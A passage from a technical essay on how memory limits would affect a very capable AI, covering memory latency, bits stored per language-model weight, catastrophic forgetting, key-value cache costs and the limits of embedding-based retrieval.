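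Milani's *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines* describes modern machines as "still far from being affected" by the limits on information density and speed, although other causes have similar effects. If all the world's data were stored on microSD cards piled into a ball, the ball would have a radius of about 31 metres, and light would take 200 ns to travel from the centre to the edge and back. Reading the flash inside a card takes at least 300 times as long. The ball would have to hold some 25 million times as much data before the two delays were equal.

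When people keep their data far away, distance already causes most of the delay in reaching it. In Reddy's example, a message takes 30 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, which is 500 times as long as a flash drive takes to find the data at the other end. In 2026, then, distance delays computers more because companies spread their data centres over continents than because any one store is too big.

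### Hiding the delay

In the memory that Bilardi and colleagues designed, the time to reach location number *x* in three dimensions grows as the cube root of *x*. Adding storage at the edge does not slow access to items near the centre.

Caches exploit this, but they must hold the requested data nearly every time to keep the average wait short. If 99 percent of requests find their data in a 10 ns cache and the rest go to a flash drive, the average wait is about 610 ns, almost all of it due to the requests that miss the cache. A thinker that kept returning to the same small part of its memory would barely be slowed by the memory's total size. Caching would do little for a thinker whose requests were spread evenly over a vast archive, because the cache would hold only a tiny fraction of what it might need next.

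Prefetching helps when the next request is predictable, as it is when someone reads a book from beginning to end. The processor can also start many requests before the first is answered. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Zen 4, Part 2* (2022) describes how one desktop processor overlaps reads and writes to hide their latency, while tracking those in progress so that they appear to happen in program order.

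A processor can read much more data per second if it starts new reads before earlier ones finish. If each read takes 100 ns and returns 64 bytes, a core that waited for each read to finish would get only 0.64 gigabytes a second. Arm compared two cloud servers and found that a single core of the faster one could read 37 gigabytes a second from main memory, while all its cores together could read 466. To reach 466 with 100 ns reads, the server has to keep about 730 of them in progress at once.

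Zinoviev (2011), in *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers*, worked out what this would require in a much larger machine. He imagined 50,000 processors running at 20 gigahertz, which together would do 10¹⁵ operations a second and send their requests to random places in a shared memory. The copper wiring, rather than the memory, would set the size of the machine, at 9.8 metres across. Each message would pass through 16 stages of switches, and Zinoviev counted every stage as a trip across the whole machine. At 9 × 10⁷ metres a second, a request and its reply would take

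2 × 9.8 × 16 / (9 × 10⁷) seconds,

or about 3.5 microseconds. A 20-gigahertz processor ticks 70,000 times in that period. To stay busy, it would need about 70,000 threads, separate strands of work that it could switch between whenever one of them was waiting for memory.

That figure is probably too high. Two parts of the machine are on average closer together than its full diameter, and using the average distance Zinoviev gives elsewhere in the paper lowers the figure to about 45,000. Processors also never reached 20 gigahertz. At 3 gigahertz and the same total performance, his formula gives a little over 10,000 threads per processor. Hardware can handle thread counts of this order. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can hold about 270,000 threads at once across its 132 processing units.

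Zinoviev's machine would need 3.5 billion of these threads, each with work to do, and the number per processor grows as the square root of the machine's performance. He concluded that such a computer would suit only massively parallel jobs. His model omits data caches because they would not help with random requests. A job with more orderly requests could use caches and would need fewer threads.

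For some programs, overlapping memory accesses can hide almost all of the latency. Bilardi and colleagues proved that if a program's addresses are fixed in advance and it has no branches, their machine can run *N* instructions in a time proportional to *N* + *a*, where *a* is the latency of the farthest memory location used. Without any overlap, the time would be proportional to *N* × *a*. With a million instructions and a latency of a thousand steps, that is roughly a million steps instead of a billion. They obtained a similar result for matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. A matrix multiplication program can calculate every address from its counters, because the addresses don't depend on the values in the matrices.

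### When each look-up depends on the last

Memory requests can't overlap when the answer to one contains the address of the next. Bilardi and colleagues call this an address dependence. When an instruction uses an earlier result only as a number in a calculation, the processor can pass that number along internally, but when the result is the address of the data the instruction needs, the processor has to wait for another trip to memory.

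A detective who looks up the owner of a car, then the owner's employer, then the employer's directors has to wait for each answer before making the next request. A chain of a thousand such look-ups would take 80 microseconds in main memory, 60 milliseconds on a flash drive and 12 seconds on a hard disk. In the diamond ball, it would take over a minute if the detective were at the centre and the items near the surface. A thousand unrelated requests could be sent at the same time, and all the answers would be back in little more than 65 milliseconds.

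A computer can sometimes fetch items in advance even when each step determines which item it needs next. To merge two alphabetical piles of exam papers, for example, a teacher repeatedly compares the top papers and takes the one that comes first, so each comparison determines which pile to draw from next. A computer that fetched one paper at a time would wait out the full latency for each. But the next few papers must come from the tops of the two piles, so it can fetch a batch from each in advance. Bilardi and colleagues showed that, with cube-root latency, this reduces the time to merge *K* items to something proportional to *K* log log *K*. The log log *K* factor is only about 5 for a trillion items, using base-2 logarithms. Milani later removed this factor by adapting an algorithm written for parallel computers.

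A processor can also guess where it will need to look next. If each answer can point to only two places, the processor can request both before it knows which one it needs. But looking ten steps ahead this way takes 2,046 requests to get ten useful answers. Guessing would be hopeless if an answer could point anywhere in a large archive.

Jaques and Rattew think the problem seldom arises in practice, because it is "extremely rare" for a single processor to make completely unpredictable queries to an enormous amount of data. Large data sets usually come with many processors. For example, they calculate that Google had only about 18 kilobytes of training data per arithmetic unit when it trained Imagen, an image generator. But developers can fix the order of training data beforehand, so the chips can locate the next item without waiting for the current one. A mind in which each recollection suggested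 the next would be much closer to the rare case, even if it had many processors.

Spreading processors through the store shortens the distance data travels for work that stays local. In *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1995) found that *n* processors can then be more than *n* times faster than one, because each also has its data close by. In *Horizons of Parallel Computation* (1995), which considers computers built at the physical limits, they concluded that a machine can keep growing efficiently only if its parts are connected to their neighbours, and that hiding latency eventually becomes infeasible.

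If processors were spread throughout the store, a chain of look-ups would no longer have to return to the centre after each answer. The processor that found one item could pass the task to the processor nearest the next item. For items scattered at random through a ball of radius *R*, each step would then be a one-way trip of 1.03*R* on average, compared with 1.5*R* for a round trip from the centre. This would cut travel time by a little under a third, but the time per step would still grow as the cube root of the size of the store.

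## Memory inside a language model: weights and context

A language model uses its weights in computing every token it produces (some designs use only part of them each time), so anything they hold can affect the next token without a chain of look-ups. It can also consult its whole context at every token. If premise 3 is right, and looking something up is not equivalent to having it built in, then weights and context are where current AI can build information in.

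A weight holds only a few bits, and changing it can damage what the model learned earlier. Adding to the context doesn't cause this damage, but each added word takes up tens of thousands of times more memory than it would on a disk.

### How many bits a weight holds

Researchers need to know exactly how much information the training data contains to measure how much a model has learned from it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used a program that gave invented people a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and turned these details into sentences. Recording one person's details takes about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million of these biographies, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

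The models stored about 2 bits per weight, across many model shapes and kinds of data. A model with 100 million weights could therefore hold the details of three or four million invented people. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation using random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so recording it without a model took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string can predict its tokens, so the string can be recorded in fewer bits. If it takes only 100 bits with the model's help, the other 604 must be stored in the model. Morris and colleagues added up these savings for models of 100,000 to 20 million weights. As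 they added data, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Experiments published in 2026 mostly gave lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on random strings of ones and zeros, some of which appeared far more often than others, and found 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per weight for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights stored at least 2 bits per added weight. The figures differ partly because researchers measured memorization differently and trained for different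 lengths of time, so neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per weight is a universal constant. But Nguyen and colleagues agree with both earlier teams that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

One recent result seems to contradict this. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier teams and reported that capacity grows exponentially with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

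That claim leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every name in the data. With 49,920 facts, the smallest successful model had only 4,617 weights outside the table. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so if those weights had stored them all, each would have had to hold about 150 bits. Computers normally use 16 or 32 bits to store a weight. The table contained 99 percent of all the weights and must have stored most of the information. Counting every weight, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight at their larger data sizes, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li had found.

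A weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, however the model is trained. That is less than five times what Morris and colleagues measured per weight. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that about √*N* weights are enough to memorise *N* facts, but *N* random facts contain at least *N* bits, so each weight would need more digits as *N* grew.

### A trillion weights and the text they learn from

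A model with a trillion weights would hold about 250 gigabytes of information if each weight held 2 bits, or 450 gigabytes if each held 3.6. Storing the weights at 16 bits each would take two terabytes, so most of that space would be wasted if the model were used as a storage device.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that text fills 60 terabytes, at least 130 times what the trillion-weight model could hold. Compressed to a tenth of its size, roughly what the best language models can achieve, the text would still be over 13 times too large for the trillion-weight model. The 8-billion-weight model therefore cannot contain even most of its training text word for word.

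A language model might contain most of the facts in a set of books without storing their exact wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes, and believed this was more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. They put those texts at 20.5 billion words, which implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. This is a guess about how repetitive books are, and nobody has counted the facts. Storing the full text would take over 100 gigabytes. A superintelligence could plausibly carry the contents of a large library in its weights, but it would need an outside copy to quote any page exactly.

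In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. A limit on memory can therefore help a model learn, and a mind with room for every passage would have less need to find what the passages have in common.

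A language model has to store rare facts individually because it cannot derive them from a pattern. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of correct answers by about the same number of percentage points. Even the largest model could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited only 10 to 50 times.

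Newer models did not clearly know more than older ones of the same size. Li estimated the gain at about 1.6 percentage points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If models had gained factual knowledge as quickly as they improved on reasoning tests, the gain would have been about 15 points a year. Li works at an AI company, Pine AI, and is the paper's only author. He dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which would tend to exaggerate larger models' advantage. This filter is less of a problem for the comparison over time, and that comparison suggests that developers have found no easy way to fit more facts into each weight.

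### Why new facts damage old ones

A computer can write a sentence to a disk once and read it back perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li's language models stored 2 bits per weight after training on each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so training a trillion-weight model on a 20-token sentence 1,000 times would take 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about two minutes on an H100 running at full speed.

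Junk text in the training data reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. When the useful text began with a marker, such as the name of a trusted website, they stored half as much.

Learning can get faster with practice. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random strings and then switched to a new set. The models learned the new strings faster than the first ones, and the largest one-layer models memorised some of the new strings after a single showing. But by the end of training, they had all forgotten the original strings.

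Training a model to answer one question can change its answer to another, because the two answers may depend on some of the same weights. Suppose a model has only three weights. It answers question A by adding the first and second, and question B by adding the second and third. The correct answers are 5 and 7. The weights start at 2, 3 and 0, so the model answers A correctly but gives 3 for B. Training on B adds 2 to both the second and third weights, so the weights become 2, 5 and 2. The model now answers B correctly, but its answer to A has changed from 5 to 7.

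Language models have billions of weights, and each weight helps with many facts, so learning a new fact can erase old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required the model to use a fact as well as recite it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

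Researchers taught a language model twenty facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model could then answer only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it could answer 46 percent. A further experiment showed that this depended on how they taught the later facts. After learning ten more facts, the model answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the original fact if they taught the later ones with varied examples, and 8 to 9 percent if they used repeated statements. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference.

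The forgotten facts were not entirely lost. For facts on which the model now failed every question, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the original statement. Typically, 69 percent of the increase from learning the fact remained. Interference may therefore damage a model's ability to use a fact more than it damages the stored fact itself. The test was hard because most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned about the world, but twenty facts is still very few for a system that is supposed to remember everything.

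### Protecting what a model already knows

In the three-weight example, weights of 2, 3 and 4 would give the right answers to both questions. Training on A and B together would find weights that work for both, so developers often mix old material into new training, a method known as replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, without keeping the old material. They had the model generate text resembling its earlier training data, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text while it learned something new.

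Replay can't help once the weights are full. Three weights can satisfy three independent equations, but a fourth equation will usually contradict the others. Marek and colleagues trained two small models, with 6 million weights each, on more Spanish. One had originally been trained on 20 tokens per weight, and its Spanish improved without its English getting worse. The other had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight and was close to its capacity, so its English got worse whenever its Spanish improved. They report that developers train some commercial models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model would have little room for later learning.

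Changing only the third weight would also have solved the problem, since question A does not use it. Jessy Lin, the Engram founder whose argument against constant lookup appeared earlier, tried this approach at Meta with Zettlemoyer and other colleagues. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), they replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a fact, they updated just the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely.

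Lin and colleagues used sparse updates to teach a model 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and 71 percent when they trained an adapter. These methods did not all use the same training algorithm, but the researchers report that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when the algorithm was the same.

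Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added similar tables to an existing model with half a billion weights. They also found less forgetting than with ordinary training, but the best rule for choosing slots differed between their two sets of questions. Neither team tested the method on anything close to a lifetime of learning. If each fact uses 500 slots, a table of a million slots can hold only 2,000 facts before they must share slots. Larger tables would postpone the problem, and facts that share slots do not always conflict, but the method relies on spare capacity to limit forgetting.

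Researchers at Google have suggested changing how often different parts of a model learn. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's models to a patient with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present conversation but cannot form new long-term memories, since a model's context changes with every token but its weights stay fixed after training. Their model, Hope, has several blocks of weights that update at different rates, so a slow block may still hold something that a fast one has lost. When they added such blocks to existing Llama models, the models learned to sort text into a growing list of categories better than models that relied on context alone.

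### What a context costs

Putting a fact in the context is far easier than training it into the weights. When O'Neill and colleagues included an invented fact in the prompt, the unmodified model answered 91 percent of questions acceptably, compared with 4 percent without it. Adding text to the prompt does not alter the weights, so it cannot damage the knowledge already stored in them.

The cost comes from how a transformer refers back to earlier text. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process the next token, the layer computes a third list, a query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then mixes the earlier values, giving the most influence to those whose keys match best. This is attention. The old keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again. The size of the cache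 in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 counts the key and the value. A head is one of several sets of comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes about 328 kilobytes. A page of 500 words takes about 220 megabytes, and a million tokens take about 328 gigabytes.

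A token of plain text takes about four bytes, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it represents. Altman's trillion tokens would need 328 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of about four million H100 chips. Even at $21 a gigabyte, the price given earlier for ordinary computer memory, that much storage would cost nearly $7 billion for each user.

Computation also grows with the length of the context. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so reading a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons per attention head, and doubling the length quadruples that number. In a model like Llama 3 70B, the weights require about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and attention adds about 2.6 million for every token already in the context. Attention therefore requires more operations than the weights beyond roughly 53,000 tokens, and about 19 times as many at a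 million tokens.

Attention compares each new token with every earlier one. With a trillion tokens of context, this would take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per new token, or about 44 minutes on one H100. The comparisons are independent, so the four million chips needed to hold the cache could divide them up and finish the arithmetic in less than a millisecond. But the chips would have to combine their results in each layer before starting the next, so the machine's size would affect its speed.

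### Smaller caches and what they lose

Engineers can shrink the cache in several ways. Llama 3 70B already shares each set of keys and values among eight query heads, which makes its cache one-eighth the size it would otherwise be. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the cache, with some loss of precision. But methods like these only divide the cache's size by a fixed amount, so it still grows with every token.

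Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Comparing a token with 2,000 earlier tokens instead of a million takes one five-hundredth as many comparisons, not counting the work of choosing the 2,000. This reduces computation, but it doesn't reduce memory use unless the software also discards the tokens it skips. Discarding them is risky because nobody can tell in advance which sentence a later question will be about.

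Other designs replace the cache with a memory of fixed size, which the model revises as it reads. The computation per token then stays the same however long the text is, but the model has to compress old material to make room for new. Behrouz and colleagues compared several such designs with an ordinary transformer on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to find information planted in a long text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the transformer and two of these designs, Hope and RWKV-7, on texts of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

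| What the model had to find | Transformer, 4,000 / 16,000 | Hope, 4,000 / 16,000 | RWKV-7, 4,000 / 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 88.6 / 79.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 |
| A number | 100 / 94.2 | 99.2 / 78.2 | 93.8 / 12.6 |
| A long random code | 78.0 / 40.8 | 73.2 / 24.8 | 63.8 / 5.8 |
| One item among several similar ones | 79.4 / 61.4 | 29.4 / 14.8 | 21.4 / 9.6 |
| Several items at once | 58.9 / 29.8 | 31.7 / 14.2 | 20.4 / 8.6 |

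The fixed-size memories did best on the passkey task, probably because the surrounding text repeats the same few sentences, leaving little else to remember. They did much worse when they had to distinguish between several similar items. A version of Hope with full attention scored about the same as the transformer on every row except the first, so the losses seem to come from compressing the context rather than from another part of Hope's design.

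The transformer's scores show that a model can accept a text without using it reliably. It kept the keys and values of all 16,000 tokens, yet it found the random code only 41 percent of the time. These were research models, and commercial ones accept far longer texts; Google has offered models that accept a million tokens since 2024. But the length a model accepts depends on its software and hardware, while the length it can use depends on the task. Finding one planted number is among the easiest tasks, and a good score on it would not show that a model could connect two remarks made forty years apart in the record of someone's life.

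Weights and context can also work together. Behrouz and colleagues tested Llama models on questions about long patient records and scientific papers, with the documents in the context. Versions with extra blocks of slowly changing weights answered better than versions that relied on context alone, and adding more levels of these blocks improved the answers further.

Moving old material from the context into the weights would save a lot of space. Altman's trillion tokens might compress to about 400 gigabytes. At 2 bits per weight, storing that would take 1.6 trillion weights, or 3.2 terabytes, about 100,000 times less than the key-value cache. But if training had to repeat everything 1,000 times, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's models, it would take a million H100s nearly four months at full speed.

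## Memory that has to be looked up

Altman's trillion tokens would take far less space as plain text than in a key-value cache, and saving text to a disk requires no training. Developers therefore leave most text outside the model and have software copy in the few pages that a task seems to need. This makes external memory cheap and easy to extend. According to premise 3, though, looking up a fact is not the same as having it built in, and the size of the difference depends on how the look-up works.

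### From a question to a page

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, typically a few hundred tokens long. At 500 tokens each, a trillion tokens make two billion passages. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search for "glasses" can find a passage about spectacles. A vector of 2,048 numbers at two bytes each takes about four kilobytes, twice as much as the passage. The vectors for two billion passages would take about eight terabytes.

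The embedding model also turns the question into a vector. The search program scores a passage by multiplying the passage's vector and the question's vector position by position and adding up the products. Scoring every passage would mean reading all eight terabytes, which would take about 18 seconds at the 466 gigabytes a second that Arm measured on its faster server.

Large systems usually search approximately instead. In one common method, an index links each vector to a few dozen similar ones. The program starts somewhere in the index, moves to the linked vector that best matches the question, and repeats this until none of the linked vectors is a better match. The program scores thousands of vectors instead of billions, but it sometimes stops too soon and misses the best passage. Each move depends on the one before, but the number of moves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number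 of passages.

The software then copies the text of the best passages into the context, and the model processes it like any other input. The table gives rough times for fetching ten passages, assuming a model like Llama 3 70B that runs on eight H100s, takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token and writes its own search request.

| Step | Rough time | Tokens the model could produce in that time |
|---|---|---|
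| Writing a 20-token search request | 400 ms | 20 |
| Turning the request into a vector | 10 ms | 0.5 |
| Searching the index | 10 ms | 0.5 |
| Fetching ten passages from flash drives in the same data centre | 1 ms | 0.05 |
| Reading the 5,000 new tokens into the context | 150 ms | 7.5 |

The whole look-up takes about 570 milliseconds, of which fetching the passages takes only one. Keeping the passages on the far side of the United States would add another 30, still far less than the model takes to write its request. So premise 2, that a larger store takes longer to reach, hardly affects retrieval by today's models. It would affect a faster model more, since one that produced tokens a thousand times faster could produce 1,500 of them in those 30 milliseconds.

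### Knowing what to ask for

Suppose an assistant has to plan a dinner for a user's friend Maria. Six years ago, in a message about a hospital visit, the user mentioned that prawns had made Maria ill. A search for "dinner ideas" probably won't find that message. The assistant has to think of searching for allergies, which it will do only if it already knows that allergies matter when cooking for guests. This supports Jessy Lin's argument that a thinker can't look everything up, because it needs some knowledge before it starts searching.

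Keyword search requires even more knowledge in advance. *A-RAG* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a keyword search tool as well as vector search. The keyword tool's instructions recommend short terms such as "Albert Einstein" and warn against long phrases such as "the person who invented the telephone". A model that doesn't know the inventor's name has to guess another word that the right passage is likely to contain.

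### What one vector can represent

Even a well-chosen question can fail if the vectors have too few dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that returns the *k* best-scoring passages out of *n*. They asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that every possible set of *k* passages is the answer to some question, with a clear gap between the scores of wanted and unwanted passages.

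Suppose that set S contains passage A but not B, while set T contains B but not A. The question for S has to score A well above B, and the question for T has to score B well above A, so the two questions can't have nearly the same vector. Each set therefore needs a question vector with some empty space around it, and a space of *d* dimensions (one for each number in the vector) has room for only so many. If every vector has length 1 and the gap in scores is 2*γ*, then

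*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets.

With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, vectors need at least 12 numbers to return any 2 passages out of a million, 425 to return any 100, and 3,296 to return any 1,000. The largest embedding models in research use about 4,096. But the requirement grows slowly with the size of the store. Returning any 100 passages out of a hundred billion takes at least 905 numbers, compared with 425 for a million.

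Real vectors may need to be longer than these minimums. Weller and colleagues also adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, without a language model, and found that vectors of 45 numbers could return every pair from at most 626 documents. Extending the trend to 4,096 numbers gave a limit of about 250 million documents, fewer than the two billion passages in Altman's trillion tokens. Extrapolating that far from 45 gives only weak evidence about large stores.

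S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, replied that 2*k* + 1 numbers are enough however many documents there are. A construction for pairs shows how this can work. Each document is assigned a different number *t* and the vector (1, *t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). A question asking for the documents numbered *a* and *b* gives each document the score −(*t* − *a*)²(*t* − *b*)², which is zero for those two and negative for all others. Multiplying out this expression gives five coefficients, which form the question's vector.

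The construction does not contradict the theorem, because it leaves almost no gap between right and wrong answers. With a million documents, terms of around 10²⁴ have to cancel and leave a difference as small as 1. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep only about seven digits, so a real search program using them would lose the difference to rounding. How many combinations a vector can represent therefore depends on both the count and the precision of its numbers.

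### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT to see how well real embedding models handle many combinations. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, who can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version includes only those 46 people.

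The table shows the percentage of right answers that three search methods placed among their first ten results. Promptriever did best of the models that use one vector per document. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, and BM25 is a long-established keyword search method.

| Search method | 46 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 90.0 | 6.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 97.6 | 34.6 |
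| BM25 | 100.0 | 90.4 |

The theorem explains less of this failure than it seems to. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents. Promptriever has 4,096 but used them badly, placing only 54 percent of the right answers in its first two results. Training another model on similar questions barely helped, though S and colleagues later closed much of the gap by training for the task.

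A model with all the descriptions in its context doesn't need to search for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. Keyword search did well mainly because the questions used the same words as the descriptions. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the descriptions with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, to below the scores of most of the single-vector models.

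Keeping one vector per token is a more general solution. The search program matches each vector in the question with the most similar vector in the document and adds up the scores, so separate parts of a question can match separate parts of a document. Jayaram (2026) proved in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that single vectors sometimes have to be much larger even to approximate these scores.

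Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved a similar result for ranking documents correctly, as a search must. Their hard cases resemble a shopper's request for a garment that is black or cream, and denim or chiffon, and striped or floral. As the number of requirements grows, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially, while the total size of a set of vectors grows much more slowly. They also tested a model that can produce either a single vector or a set of vectors on 50,000 invented products. After they trained both versions on similar requests, the set of vectors placed about twice as many correct products in the first two results as the single vector did.

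The disadvantage, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes, is that storage grows with the number of tokens and scoring takes more work. At 128 numbers per token, the vectors for a 500-token passage take 31 times as much space as a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The vectors for a trillion tokens would take 256 terabytes, which is still less than a thousandth of the size of the key-value cache.

### Choosing from a larger store

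Stored passages are not labeled as relevant. A thinker with limited attention has to ignore most of what it has stored, so extra storage might make the relevant ones harder to find by adding more passages to reject.

The LIMIT results fit this argument. Both versions have the same questions and right answers, but adding 49,954 people irrelevant to the questions cut Promptriever's score from 90 percent to 7. To see how this can happen, suppose that a relevant passage outscores all but one in a million of the irrelevant ones. In a store of 10,000 passages, it will almost certainly come first. In a store of two billion, about 2,000 irrelevant passages will rank above it, and a model that reads only the first ten will miss it.

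But BM25 lost less than ten points when the same people were added, so the damage depends heavily on the search method. LIMIT is also an unusually hard case, because every added description looks much like the right ones, whereas most of a real archive has nothing to do with any given question. Still, more information makes selection harder even when it doesn't have to be looked up. In tests by Behrouz and colleagues, a transformer found a random code only about half as often when its context was four times longer.

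### Facts that nobody fetches together

An archive might hold one report that a bridge's bolts contain a certain alloy, and another, filed years later, that the alloy turns brittle below −20 °C. A model with both reports in its context would easily spot the danger. But if nobody asks about the bridge or the alloy, nothing prompts the model to fetch either report, and it may never connect them.

The model could look for such connections when idle, but there are too many pairs to check. A million passages form 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, reading them all would take a model like Llama 3 70B about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would keep 2,200 H100s busy for a year at full speed. Those passages total half a billion tokens, and Altman's trillion would contain four million times as many pairs. Searching for passages similar to each new one would take far less computation, but it could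 miss a connection between a report about a bridge and a report about metallurgy, because the two may not look alike.

When a question needs several facts, the model can fetch them one after another, but errors build up. If each search succeeds 90 percent of the time and the model needs five facts in a row, it gets all five only 59 percent of the time, unless it notices a failed search and tries again. Models called agents, which search repeatedly and use each result to choose the next request, can recover from some of these failures.

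*GrepSeek* (2026) tested an agent trained to run keyword searches directly on the text instead of using vector search. The agent averaged 0.52 out of 1 over eight sets of questions, some of which required several facts. It did significantly better than the best system that used vector search, and it also beat systems that search once and then answer. An untrained agent averaged 0.42 to 0.44 whichever kind of search it used, which suggests that learning how to search matters at least as much as the search engine. Vector search still works better when a passage words a fact differently from the question.

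Agents have trouble with long searches. As *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) explains, many keyword matches are irrelevant to the question, so the agent wastes steps, and the results quickly overflow its context. The software therefore deletes older results as the search goes on. If one of them matters later, the agent has to find it again.

Models do not always connect the facts stored in their weights either. The model that O'Neill and colleagues tested answered questions about invented facts far better when the facts were in its prompt than after it had learned a series of them in training. A model may therefore use a fact it has retrieved better than one in its weights. But a fact stored outside the model cannot influence its thinking until it is looked up.

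### Large tables inside a model

Some designs fall between the two kinds of memory. The model learns the memory's contents in training, as it learns its other weights, but uses only a small part of the memory for each token.

An ordinary transformer uses every weight to process every token, so doubling the weights doubles the computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights among many small networks called experts. A router in each layer scores the experts for the current token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. These scores depend on what the model has just computed, so it's impossible to be sure which experts a layer needs until the last moment, and developers normally keep all of them in fast memory.

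A memory layer goes further and replaces the experts with a table of millions of small entries. Each entry has a key, and the layer reads the few entries whose keys best match the current token. Comparing the token with a million keys would be slow, so designers build each key from two halves, each with 1,000 possibilities. The layer can then find the best matches with about 2,000 comparisons. Berges and colleagues at Meta developed the idea for large models in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). The million-slot table that Lin and colleagues used to reduce forgetting was also a memory layer.

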